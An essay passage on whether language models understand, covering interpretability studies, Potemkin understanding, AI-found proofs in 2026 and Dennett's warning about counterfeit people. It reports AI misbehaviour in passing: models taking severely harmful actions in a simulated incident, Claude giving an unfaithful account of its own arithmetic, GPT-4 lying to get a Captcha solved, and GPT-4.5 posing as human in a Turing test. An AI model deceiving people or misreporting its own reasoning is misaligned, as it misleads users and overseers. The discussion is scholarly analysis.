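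Luchins's participants met the first three conditions, and they understood subtraction. People also give stock answers to altered questions. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most say two, even if they know it was Noah. So such an error doesn't by itself show that a system comprehends nothing.

People and language models may differ in how they respond to correction. Someone who misses the error in the Moses question can see it after a brief hint, and will probably watch for the next one. General warnings help language models much less. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of advice on four models, such as telling them to list the conditions that the goal requires. Only one of the twelve combinations gave a statistically reliable improvement, and it was small. When told to list conditions, GPT-5.4 mainly produced more that didn't apply. Naming the missing requirement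 did help the models that tended to overlook it. However, nobody has given people and models the same series of corrections, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### How large a niche would be enough

Developers can also respond by training on more kinds of situation, and this often works. In a simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic found that adding training environments aimed at alignment reduced biased reasoning on a test the models hadn't trained on, which suggests the benefit can extend beyond the situations covered in training.

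If a system worked well in every situation it would ever meet, it would be fair to question the charge that it lacks comprehension. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) recommends separating the question of which tasks a system can reliably perform from the question of whether it has a humanlike mind. Someone who only wants help with a tax form needs only a system that never fails on tax forms. People also fail under some conditions, so a standard that required success under every possible condition would make everyone sphexish.

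But a niche can grow either because developers add cases one at a time or because the network learns what the cases have in common, so that a few examples cover many others. The defended Go programs' niches grew mostly in the first way, and Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, too many to cover one at a time. The gap was also invisible in normal use. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but apparently no one exploited the ring until researchers built a program to search for weaknesses.

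A large niche therefore protects a system well against chance but poorly against an opponent who can choose the conditions. It is useful to measure how far each correction generalizes, for example by training a model on altered riddles and then testing it on altered legal questions, or by training a Go program on small rings and testing it on large ones. If each correction removes a whole family of failures, and determined searchers take longer and longer to find another, calling the system sphexish no longer means much. In Go, as of 2024, a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender could still win 81% of games against it.

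## Whether language models understand: evidence from inside and from behaviour

Riddles and encircled stones can show where a trained skill fails, but not how a network succeeds. A model that adds correctly may have memorised the sums, or it may have learned something general about numbers. Researchers can sometimes find out which, because they can record what happens inside a network and change any part of it.

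### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from 2024. A single neuron in such a model tends to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. They therefore built a substitute network with 30 million units called features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, they traced which features activate which others, then checked the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

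The model adds 36 and 59 along two paths at the same time. On the first, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. On the second, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the paths determine the answer, because 95 is the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5. The second path uses a memorised entry from the one-digit addition table, as most people do. The first path is not part of the method schools teach, and the model never carries a one.

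The model also uses the same parts in different contexts, which is better evidence of understanding than the results so far, since those could come from just a more compact version of the clerk's card. In a list of academic references, for example, it had to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal started in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The feature for 6 and 9 became active even though the reference had no plus sign and didn't mention adding. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The same feature also helped the model predict times in a table of astronomical observations.

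This is good evidence for two of the signs of comprehension. The mechanism is small compared with the range of cases it handles, and it works even in cases that look nothing like a textbook sum. But Lindsey and colleagues don't know how the model first recognises that a situation calls for addition and finds the right numbers to add, which is an important part of the task. They also warn that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successes.

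### An explanation with no connection to the skill

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It answered, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". They traced this conversation too and found the same two paths.

The model's answer correctly explains why 36 and 59 make 95, but it is a false report of what the model did. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, whereas it learned to add because correct sums improved its predictions. Nothing in pretraining makes its explanations match the way it adds. Presumably, if one damaged the model's last-digit path, it would get sums wrong but still describe the carrying method correctly.

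A model's explanation of its reasoning does sometimes match its internal process. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a problem that required the square root of 0.64, in which the model's written steps corresponded to internal features for the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model's written steps described a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When the model was given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to the hinted answer. Readers could not have told from the text alone which explanations were accurate.

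Writing out steps before answering is different from explaining an answer afterwards. If a model writes "carry the 1" before it answers, those words can affect what it writes next, so it may really be using the carrying method in its written steps. Newer models do a lot of their work this way, which makes their explanations more likely to match how they reached their answers but doesn't guarantee it.

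People also misdescribe some of their own skills, even in arithmetic. In 1998 the psychologists Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave young schoolchildren problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. Most of the children began to answer too quickly to have done the calculation, which meant that they had found the shortcut of ignoring the fives. But they still said they had added and then subtracted. After some more problems, they could describe the shortcut. Nothing comparable happens to a model whose weights stay fixed. Developers could train a model to describe its methods more accurately, but they would first have to know what the methods are.

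### Othello boards and planetary orbits

The best-known evidence that networks can form the kind of model the inner-model account requires comes from the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li of Harvard and his colleagues trained a small network to predict moves from written records of games. The network was given only the names of squares, with no board or list of rules, but it learned to propose legal moves almost every time. The researchers could tell from its internal activity which player's disc was on each square. When they changed that activity to represent a flipped disc, the network proposed moves that were legal on the altered board, even when that board could not arise in a real game.

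In 2024 other researchers analysed the same network and concluded that it kept track of the board with many narrow rules, each suited to certain squares and situations, rather than one general procedure. That makes the result less impressive, but the network still used a record of the board that nobody had given it.

A language model can pass the same kind of test. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced its features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento", much as the delivery driver changes her route when someone persuades her that Mill Street is one-way. The model also had a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, alongside the two-step route through Texas.

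The strongest evidence on the other side concerns gravity. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits well enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later found a law that explains the orbits and also applies to tides and cannonballs. The force between two bodies of masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$ is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), asked whether a network that had reached Kepler's level would also have found Newton's law. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' paths accurately. They then gave it a small amount of data on a new task, which was to predict the forces on the planets.

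Many different rules fit a small amount of data, so the rule a network learns from it shows what the network was already biased towards. If the network had been using Newton's law to predict orbits, it should have needed very little data to get the forces right. It got them wrong, and when the researchers had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions, the result was a nonsensical law of force. They also found that networks that did better on this kind of test were easier to adapt to new tasks in the same subject, so the missing law matters in practice.

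Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made the popular argument that predicting text very well requires understanding the reality that produced the text. Vafa's network predicted orbits very well without finding the law that produced them. So accurate prediction doesn't guarantee this kind of understanding, though it may still make it likely when the data are more varied. The network had only orbits to learn from, while Newton could also think about falling bodies and the tides. The network also wasn't a chatbot. Any current chatbot can state Newton's law, because people have written it down many times, but that doesn't show whether the chatbot can use it.

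### Defining a concept and then misusing it

Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested for that gap between stating a concept and using it in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), named after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They point out that a short exam works for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who can explain a concept properly can usually use it. If a model misunderstands in ways that no person would, it could pass the same exam and still not understand the concept.

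"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 55% of the time at classifying examples, 40% at producing new ones, and 40% at editing a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme.

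The models misclassified only a little over a quarter of the examples. The reported figure is 55% because classifying was a yes-or-no task, on which guessing would be right half the time, and the researchers doubled the error rate so that 100% would correspond to guessing. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025, and most answered without extended reasoning.

A more basic problem is that a definition is a weak test for people too. Plenty of students can define the sunk-cost fallacy, which is continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it, and then miss an example of it in the next question. To show that models are different, we would need data on how people who gave correct definitions answered the same questions. But the model's failure with the rhyme is hard to explain this way. Someone who knows what an ABAB rhyme is, and can hear that a word doesn't rhyme,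 will rarely put it in the gap. The model had both abilities but didn't combine them, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku could add and could explain addition without connecting the two.

### Proofs that nobody had written before

When a model does well, one can always suspect that the answer was already published. In 2026, work in mathematics provided clear evidence against that suspicion.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars, is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must continue to do so, or whether its speed can become infinite. Quanta Magazine explains that mathematicians had sometimes tried awkward outside forces to make fluids behave oddly, but the prize problem requires a smooth force. In September, OpenAI's internal model proved that the equations can break down. Scientific American's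 *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that only one of the seven problems had been solved before. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge announced a stronger result in November.

That announcement got little attention, because on the same day Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the function that begins

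$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers for which the sum makes no sense. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of $s$ is ½. This would limit how far the prime numbers can deviate from their average pattern. For instance, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for that number is wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

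Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled it, and several independently written checkers had accepted it.

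Claude could not have memorised this proof, because it did not exist before, so it is a very strong example of coping with something new. It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the model. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Those single-prompt results are better evidence of what a model can do without an expert. But Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

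Lean also does some of the checking that would otherwise require comprehension. It rejects a bad step immediately, so a system can make many attempts and keep those that pass. This is Dennett's generate and test, with Lean as the environment. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador, who says he is no mathematician, similarly likens Claude's approach to that of the chess computer Deep Blue. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through far more moves than a person could.

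Searching can't be the whole explanation, for the same reason that Block's table can't exist. Even a 50-step proof with 100 options at each step would leave $10^{100}$ sequences to try, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Since a checker can reject steps but can't suggest them, whatever suggested them had to be very good at telling promising ideas from hopeless ones. In a human mathematician, we would call that ability a large part of understanding the subject.

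We can't learn much about what Claude grasped from the proof's length of 17 million lines. We might expect an author who understood the argument to write it more briefly, but the length was partly a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge admitted making it long on purpose because he finds big numbers funny. He had also said that a written version would fill more than 250,000 pages, but the real figure was 60,000. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version in about 76,000 lines, less than half of one percent of the original.

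A better test would be whether Claude can explain the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein is working on a readable guide with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements in ordinary mathematical terms, none of which it proves outright. It is early to expect more two days after the announcement. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that people have already extracted the ideas from an earlier AI proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and that one mathematician called the implications "staggering".

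### Whose understanding?

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said of the Riemann proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", where "we" meant people. Mathematicians had already been arguing about this for months. In September, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of progress in understanding because it required new ideas, which others then spent years simplifying until students could learn them. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce a flood of true statements and break what they call the "human transmission chain".

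The declaration is about people's understanding of mathematics, as some of the mathematicians have said elsewhere, and it doesn't claim that the models don't understand mathematics. Peter Scholze, one of the 25, says in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that the goal of mathematical research is "human understanding", and Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, describes the aim in the same way. A model that understood every line of its proof would still fall short of this aim if it taught nobody anything.

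Solving and understanding can also occur separately in people. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but he learned a lot. He took the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and so on. For cubes, the third row of differences is always 6, and he went on to discover the general rule that for $n$th powers the $n$th row is always $n!$, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$.

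The opposite case, success without understanding, is common in professional mathematics. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. Some proofs, such as that of the classification of finite simple groups, are too long for any one person to absorb. A mathematician who relies on such a theorem is, for that step of the argument, in the position of the clerk with the card. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan asks why anyone should assume that AI will get extremely good at proving theorems without coming to understand them, a question the declaration leaves out.

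Mathematicians could test whether Claude understands a proof it has written in the same way they examine doctoral students. An examiner could ask which step is the key one, what would go wrong without a particular assumption, and whether the method extends to a neighbouring problem. Good answers, checked in Lean, would be much better evidence of comprehension than the proof itself.

### Four positions, and how they fare

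Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They treated meaning as a set of pairs,

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

where $E$ contains expressions and $I$ contains the things that speakers intend to communicate by them. To understand an expression is to get from it to the intention. They imagined two castaways on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually cuts in to impersonate one of the castaways. It manages small talk. But when the other castaway writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to use some sticks for defence, the octopus is lost, because it has never had anything to do with bears or sticks.

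Chatbots now give sensible advice about bear attacks. Bender and Koller could reply that the web contains plenty of such advice. The Othello network is harder for them to explain, because it was trained only on the names of squares yet recovered the state of the board those names referred to. They could still say that a board position is not an intention, and that the researchers supplied the interpretation. Their argument about learning from text alone also applies less and less to actual models, which developers now train on pictures, people's preferences and the results of running code.

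Christoph Durt, Tom Froese and Thomas Fuchs reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by a different route. They accept that patterns in text reflect a good deal of meaning, and say that this is why language models sound as if they understand. But they think the models capture common patterns of public language use, including clichés, and not the minds of the people who use the language. This fits Claude's claim that it carried the one, which is how people usually describe addition. It also fits the models that treated an ordinary question as a trick. It doesn't fit the way Claude actually added, by combining a rough estimate with a last digit. Hardly anyone writes about that method, so the model can't have copied it as a cliché. The view doesn't account for new proofs either, since they aren't common patterns of language use.

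At the other extreme, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) defend what they call the "Whole Hog Thesis", that systems such as ChatGPT have understanding, beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. They leave consciousness aside. They start from everyday observations, for example that ChatGPT answers questions, and argue that something that answers a question knows the answer, something that knows a thing believes it, and so on. They don't think errors count against this, because people make errors too.

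Cappelen and Dever are right that a list of failures proves little. But the inference from answering a question to knowing the answer is weakest where we most need it. When asked how it had done an addition, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave an answer, but it didn't know. Children gave Siegler and Stern the same sort of wrong answer, so this can't show that the model knows nothing. It does show that one ability is poor evidence of another that would normally accompany it in an adult, and Cappelen and Dever's argument depends on such connections.

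Alex Grzankowski and colleagues (2025) examine two common arguments against the claim that language models have minds. The first is that a model's abilities break down when the task changes. The second is that its behaviour can be explained by how it came about, for instance as mere next-word prediction. They find that both arguments challenge the view that models have minds like ours, but that neither rules out mental states altogether. They would allow us to ascribe undemanding states, such as knowledge and belief, to a model unless there is evidence against doing so in the particular case, but they urge more caution about consciousness.

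The evidence supports them on both points. Mancoridis and colleagues found real failures, but a model that misclassifies a quarter of the examples classifies the rest correctly. And researchers couldn't work out how a model adds just from knowing that it learned by predicting text. They had to look inside the model, where they found a mechanism that works on journal volumes as well as sums.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, uses this kind of evidence to distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when it connects the different appearances of one thing, as when a single internal feature responds to different references to Texas. It understands the state of the world when it connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding when it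 finds a compact mechanism that links separate facts and no longer relies on a collection of them.

This lets us give different verdicts on different subjects, as we do with people. Claude 3.5 Haiku has the facts about state capitals and relies on them. Its method of addition is at least partly principled, because a few features handle thousands of different sums. Vafa's network predicted orbits without learning the principle behind them. Haiku's account of how it adds comes only from what people have written about how they add. None of this would persuade Searle, who would say that Beckmann and Queloz have described more and more elaborate syntax. But judging each subject separately fits the experiments better than either denying that models understand or saying that they understand fully.

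Beckmann and Queloz add that this understanding is very unlike ours, because a model often runs several mechanisms side by side for the same task, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's two ways of reaching the answer "Austin". When the two mechanisms agree, nobody can tell from the answer which one produced it. Changing the question can make them disagree, and the model may then give the shortcut's answer even though it also has the better mechanism.

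## Chatbots as counterfeit people: Dennett's last warning

In May 2023, eleven months before he died, Dennett published the essay *The Problem With Counterfeit People* in The Atlantic. He used the term "counterfeit people" for AI systems that pass for human beings in digital interactions. He called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and wanted to make it a crime to create them. The danger he described does not depend on how much a chatbot understands, since it could deceive people about what it is whether it understood very little or everything it wrote.

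### From forged money to forged people

Dennett compared chatbots to forged money. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reproduces the main passages of his essay.

1. People take the intentional stance towards anything that seems to talk sensibly, crediting it with beliefs and desires. They do so without choosing to, and even experts find it almost impossible to resist.
2. Chatbots talk sensibly, so whoever controls them can get people to treat them as persons.
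3. People depend on what others tell them. This works only while they generally trust testimony, just as trade works only while people generally trust money.
4. Counterfeit people spoil trust in testimony as forged notes spoil trust in money, because everyone has to start doubting the genuine ones too.
5. Societies treat forgery as a serious crime because of the damage it does to trust.
6. Making counterfeit people and passing them on should therefore be serious crimes as well.

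Dennett also proposed a technical safeguard similar to the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on most of the world's banknotes that lets photocopiers detect and block attempts to copy them. He wanted AI systems to watermark their output, and phones, computers and televisions to detect the watermark and warn their users. Anyone who removed the watermark would face "horrific penalties", and developers would be liable for misuse of their products even if nobody could prove negligence.

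The first premise has good support. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on why people see minds in things that may not have them. In a classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers watched moving triangles and circles and described a pursuit, a conflict and an escape. One explanation is that mistaking a predator for a bush could kill our ancestors, while the opposite mistake did them little harm. Fluent language is a much stronger cue than a moving triangle, since until recently only people produced it. Freire and colleagues compare the effect to seeing faces in clouds, and note that it may persist even when people know they are talking to a program.

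The second premise doesn't follow from the first as directly as Dennett suggested. His essay equates treating something as a person with taking the intentional stance, but someone playing against a chess computer takes that stance without mistaking the machine for a person. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, adds that people have often treated other people as things. He concludes that Dennett must have meant systems that companies design to make us treat them as persons. This narrower claim is easier to defend, and it means that companies have a choice, because they decide whether a chatbot has a human name and voice or talks about its feelings.

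### Software that breeds

Dennett was also alarmed that AI systems could evolve outside human control. In an October 2023 interview, Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI*, he described them as memes, his usual word for pieces of culture that spread by copying. Software is copied very accurately and changes very fast, and anything that is copied with changes can evolve. He recalled Darwin's observation that the key to domestication is control of reproduction. Nobody controls the breeding of rats, pigeons or bedbugs, though they live alongside us, and feral pigs descend from animals whose breeding people once controlled. Dennett thought people had already lost control of how some software reproduces.

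The only case Dennett gave in the interview came from OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4, in which the model deceived a person into solving a Captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. This is an example of deception, but it does not show a model reproducing.

A weaker version of his claim is more plausible. If thousands of people ran chatbots with different invented personalities, copied the ones that made money and dropped the rest, the personalities would become better at holding people's attention, even if nobody knew why the successful ones worked. People would still do the copying, but they would have little control over what the personalities became.

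### What is the counterfeit a fake of?

Many readers thought Dennett had contradicted himself. He had argued for decades that if the intentional stance predicts something's behaviour richly and reliably, it really has beliefs. He also held that comprehension consists of competences. A chatbot that behaved enough like a person would then seem to have everything he thought a mind consisted of. One commenter on Daily Nous imagined a reader of Dennett who finds it useful to treat counterfeit people as real, and asked what principled answer Dennett could give.

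noeticengines, in *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people*, puts the objection in terms of zombies. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a conscious human being but isn't conscious. Dennett thought the idea made no sense, because nothing would be left for the zombie to lack. The blogger asked whether he was now treating language models as zombies, and gave both of his arguments to the chatbot Claude 2, which replied that he was being inconsistent.

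The zombie comparison fails because a zombie has to match a person in everything it does, while a chatbot that passes for human in a short exchange of messages matches a person in very little. The objection about belief is harder to answer, but another Daily Nous commenter pointed out that Dennett had complained about counterfeit *people*, not counterfeit intentional systems. He never thought that every intentional system was a person. The blogger wrote to Dennett and similarly concluded that he allowed for conscious things that are not persons.

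### Six conditions for being a person

Almost fifty years earlier, Dennett had explained what else a person needs. *Conditions of Personhood* (1976) discusses six conditions for being a person in the moral sense, someone with rights and responsibilities.

1. A person is rational.
2. Others can ascribe beliefs, desires and similar states to a person.
3. Whether something is a person depends partly on the stance that others take towards it.
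4. A person can take the same stance towards others.
5. A person can communicate in words.
6. A person is conscious in a special way, which involves self-consciousness.

The first three conditions depend on one another, and anything that meets them is an intentional system. They are easy to meet: Dennett was willing to count a potted ivy as a very low-grade intentional system, because we can predict that it will grow round a corner by saying it "seeks" the light. A chatbot in 2026 meets these conditions far better than the ivy or a chess computer, because we can usefully ascribe beliefs to it about almost any subject.

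Dennett looked to deception for evidence of the fourth condition. Peter Ashley had told him about a dog that wanted the chair he was sitting in. She went to the front door and scratched at it, and when he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She seemed to be trying to make Ashley believe something false. But Dennett saw that she might just have learned that scratching at the door makes Ashley stand up, so a new trick would have been better evidence.

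GPT-4's behaviour in the Captcha test is evidence of this better kind. It told the person that it was visually impaired, which suited the situation and could work only by giving the person a false belief. Even if the model had picked up a common excuse from its training text, that wouldn't have troubled Dennett in 1976. He said then that a bird pretending to have a broken wing meets the condition as well as any human does, although its trick is instinctive.

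The fifth condition is stricter than it sounds. Dennett relied on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends

1. her audience to respond in a certain way,
2. her audience to recognise that she intends this, and
3. her audience to respond because they recognise it.

If Dennett left out china his daughter had broken so that his wife would see it, he would not be telling her anything in Grice's sense, because she could draw the right conclusion without realising that he had put it there. Dennett said that people did not yet communicate with computers in this sense either, because a programmer did not need the machine to recognise her intentions. He left open that later computers might be different, and they are. A chatbot asked to shorten a speech but keep the joke about the vicar has to work out what the user wants.

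It is less clear whether a chatbot has a speaker's intentions. But Dennett thought people are seldom aware of having Grice's complicated intentions, and he cared instead about whether their talk fits the pattern. By that standard, a chatbot probably meets the fifth condition too. In the same discussion, he argued that communication works only if the audience has good reason to trust the speaker, and that lies succeed only where most people tell the truth. This is the third premise of the 2023 argument.

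Chatbots fall short on the sixth condition, which Dennett took partly from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. To be responsible for an action, a person must be aware of it and in a special position to say why they did it. Someone who can give and weigh reasons can also be argued out of doing something. Users can often argue a chatbot out of an answer, but the chatbot is poorly placed to explain itself. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition by saying that it carried the one, it had no better access to its own method than an outsider would.

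The other part came from Harry Frankfurt, who thought that persons have second-order volitions. A smoker has one if he wants to lose his desire for cigarettes and wants that wish to prevail over the craving. Frankfurt called creatures without such volitions "wantons" and counted animals and small children among them. Dennett added that to act on a second-order volition, people have to use arguments, threats or bribes on themselves, as they would on someone else.

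Dennett said in 2023 that chatbots lack the higher-order desires that persons have. A chatbot can write that it wishes it flattered people less, but if its weights are fixed, it cannot train itself out of the habit. An agent that keeps notes could leave itself a reminder, which is a small step towards what Dennett had in mind. It is also doubtful that chatbots have many ordinary desires. *Desire homuncularism* suggests that their goals may be as thin as a thermostat's, and quotes the philosopher Keith Frankish's description of them as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they know a lot but want nothing.

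Dennett can therefore answer the charge of inconsistency by saying that a chatbot may have real beliefs and some real understanding, but its accountability is fake. A witness who lies can lose her job, her friends or her freedom, and the people who listen to her rely on that. A chatbot that poses as a witness seems to offer the same guarantee, but like a forged banknote, it has nothing to back it up.

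The word "counterfeit" still fits awkwardly with Dennett's 1976 essay. A banknote is either genuine or counterfeit, but Dennett said that nobody meets the six conditions of personhood perfectly and that any "passing grade" would be arbitrary. He also began the essay by saying that what is important about us is that we are persons, not that we belong to the same species. By his account, an AI system that met the conditions as well as we do would be a person. Lawmakers can avoid both problems by prohibiting false claims to be human, which are usually easy to check.

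### Other objections to the warning

The philosopher John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, doubts that the threat comes mainly from AI's resemblance to people. Many kinds of AI could threaten freedom. For example, a program that decides which posts people see can control their attention even though nobody mistakes it for a person. A commenter on Schliesser's post noted that human fraudsters already deceive lonely people on dating apps.

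Danaher himself partly answers the objection by noting that AI makes deception easier to control and scale up. Someone who wanted 10,000 human agents to befriend voters under false names would have to recruit and pay them, and some would refuse or talk to a journalist. The damage to trust in testimony also depends specifically on impersonation. But the objection is right about manipulation, because Dennett's ban would do little to stop a chatbot from trying to manipulate people while openly admitting that it is a chatbot.

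Schliesser questions the history behind the comparison with money. He thinks forgery mainly hurt the sovereign, who wanted control of the coinage, and that forged money was often useful when coins were scarce. Britain and other countries dropped the death penalty for forgery in the nineteenth century, by which time power had moved from monarchs to parliaments. This weakens the fifth premise, but counterfeit people also differ from counterfeit money in a way that makes them look worse. A forged coin works as well as a real one if everyone accepts it, whereas a fake eyewitness has still seen nothing however many people believe the story, and wider belief increases the harm.

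Schliesser also thinks Dennett was wrong to say that democracy depends on informed consent. Large democracies get by with poorly informed voters because parties, the press and interest groups make up for some of what voters don't know. That description is fair, but these institutions also need to know whom they are dealing with. A member of parliament who gets 5,000 letters about a hospital closure learns something only if most of them come from constituents.

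His practical and more serious worry is that fear of fake people could lead governments to build a surveillance system in which everyone must keep proving who they are. Dennett's watermark would avoid this at first because it marks only the machines. But criminals would use systems without it, which would give banks and websites a reason to check people instead.

Danaher's own objection is that educated people may fear counterfeit people because the technology erodes their advantage. He cites three studies in which less skilled workers gained most from using generative AI. He offers this as speculation, and adds that the studies were early, that the owners of the technology may gain most in the end, and that his objection doesn't answer Dennett's other fears. Even if he is right about the motive, the argument against counterfeit people could still be sound. A clerk who uses a chatbot to draft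 a report also doesn't need it to pose as a human being, so a ban on counterfeits wouldn't take away her gains.

### How well do chatbots pass?

Dennett had seen an imitation of himself before he wrote the essay. In March 2022, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser trained GPT-3 further on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles, as they describe in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (2023). They asked Dennett ten questions on subjects such as free will, God and the self, then asked the model the same questions. For each question they collected four of the model's answers, about as long as Dennett's, without picking the best ones. Participants saw the five answers in random order and had to identify Dennett's, which they would do 20% of the time by guessing.

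| Group | Number of people | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% |
| Ordinary participants | 98 | 24% |

Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected the experts to get at least 80%. The ordinary participants, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, did not score significantly better than chance. Experts did best on two questions that contained an accidental clue. Dennett called the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model nearly always used their surnames. The model was not simply copying, since a search of its 40 answers found only 21 strings of six or more words that also occurred in its training texts, mostly stock phrases and book titles.

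The experts did worst on the question of whether we could build a robot with beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they can't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby". Only five of the 25 experts chose his answer. Eleven chose one of the model's answers, which suggested that some existing robots already had beliefs and sounded more like his published work. Dennett later wrote that he wished he had added that chess computers are agents of a very limited sort.

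The experiment shows that a model can fake a philosopher's style for a paragraph, but not that it could have defended its answers, because nobody could ask a follow-up question. Some answers were also bad. In one, the model compared treating animals humanely to treating a stone well, and experts rated it 1.2 out of 5 for likeness to Dennett.

A Turing test does allow further questions. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gave each judge up to five minutes to question a person and a machine side by side. They analysed 1,023 games, played by students and paid online participants. GPT-4.5 did best when told to play a shy young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Judges then picked it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual people. Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, got 56% with the same instructions.

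When GPT-4.5 had no persona, judges took it for a human only 36% of the time. The researchers had still told it to convince the judge that it was human, so the gap came from the character they had written for it. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, got 23%, which suggests that the judges were not just guessing and that some people will mistake even a simple program for a human.

The judges made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were right most often when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few tried this. Dennett had distinguished friendly conversation from aggressive probing, and GPT-4.5 passed a test that was mostly friendly conversation. That is the relevant kind of test for his warning, because people don't usually interrogate someone who messages them about a flat to rent.

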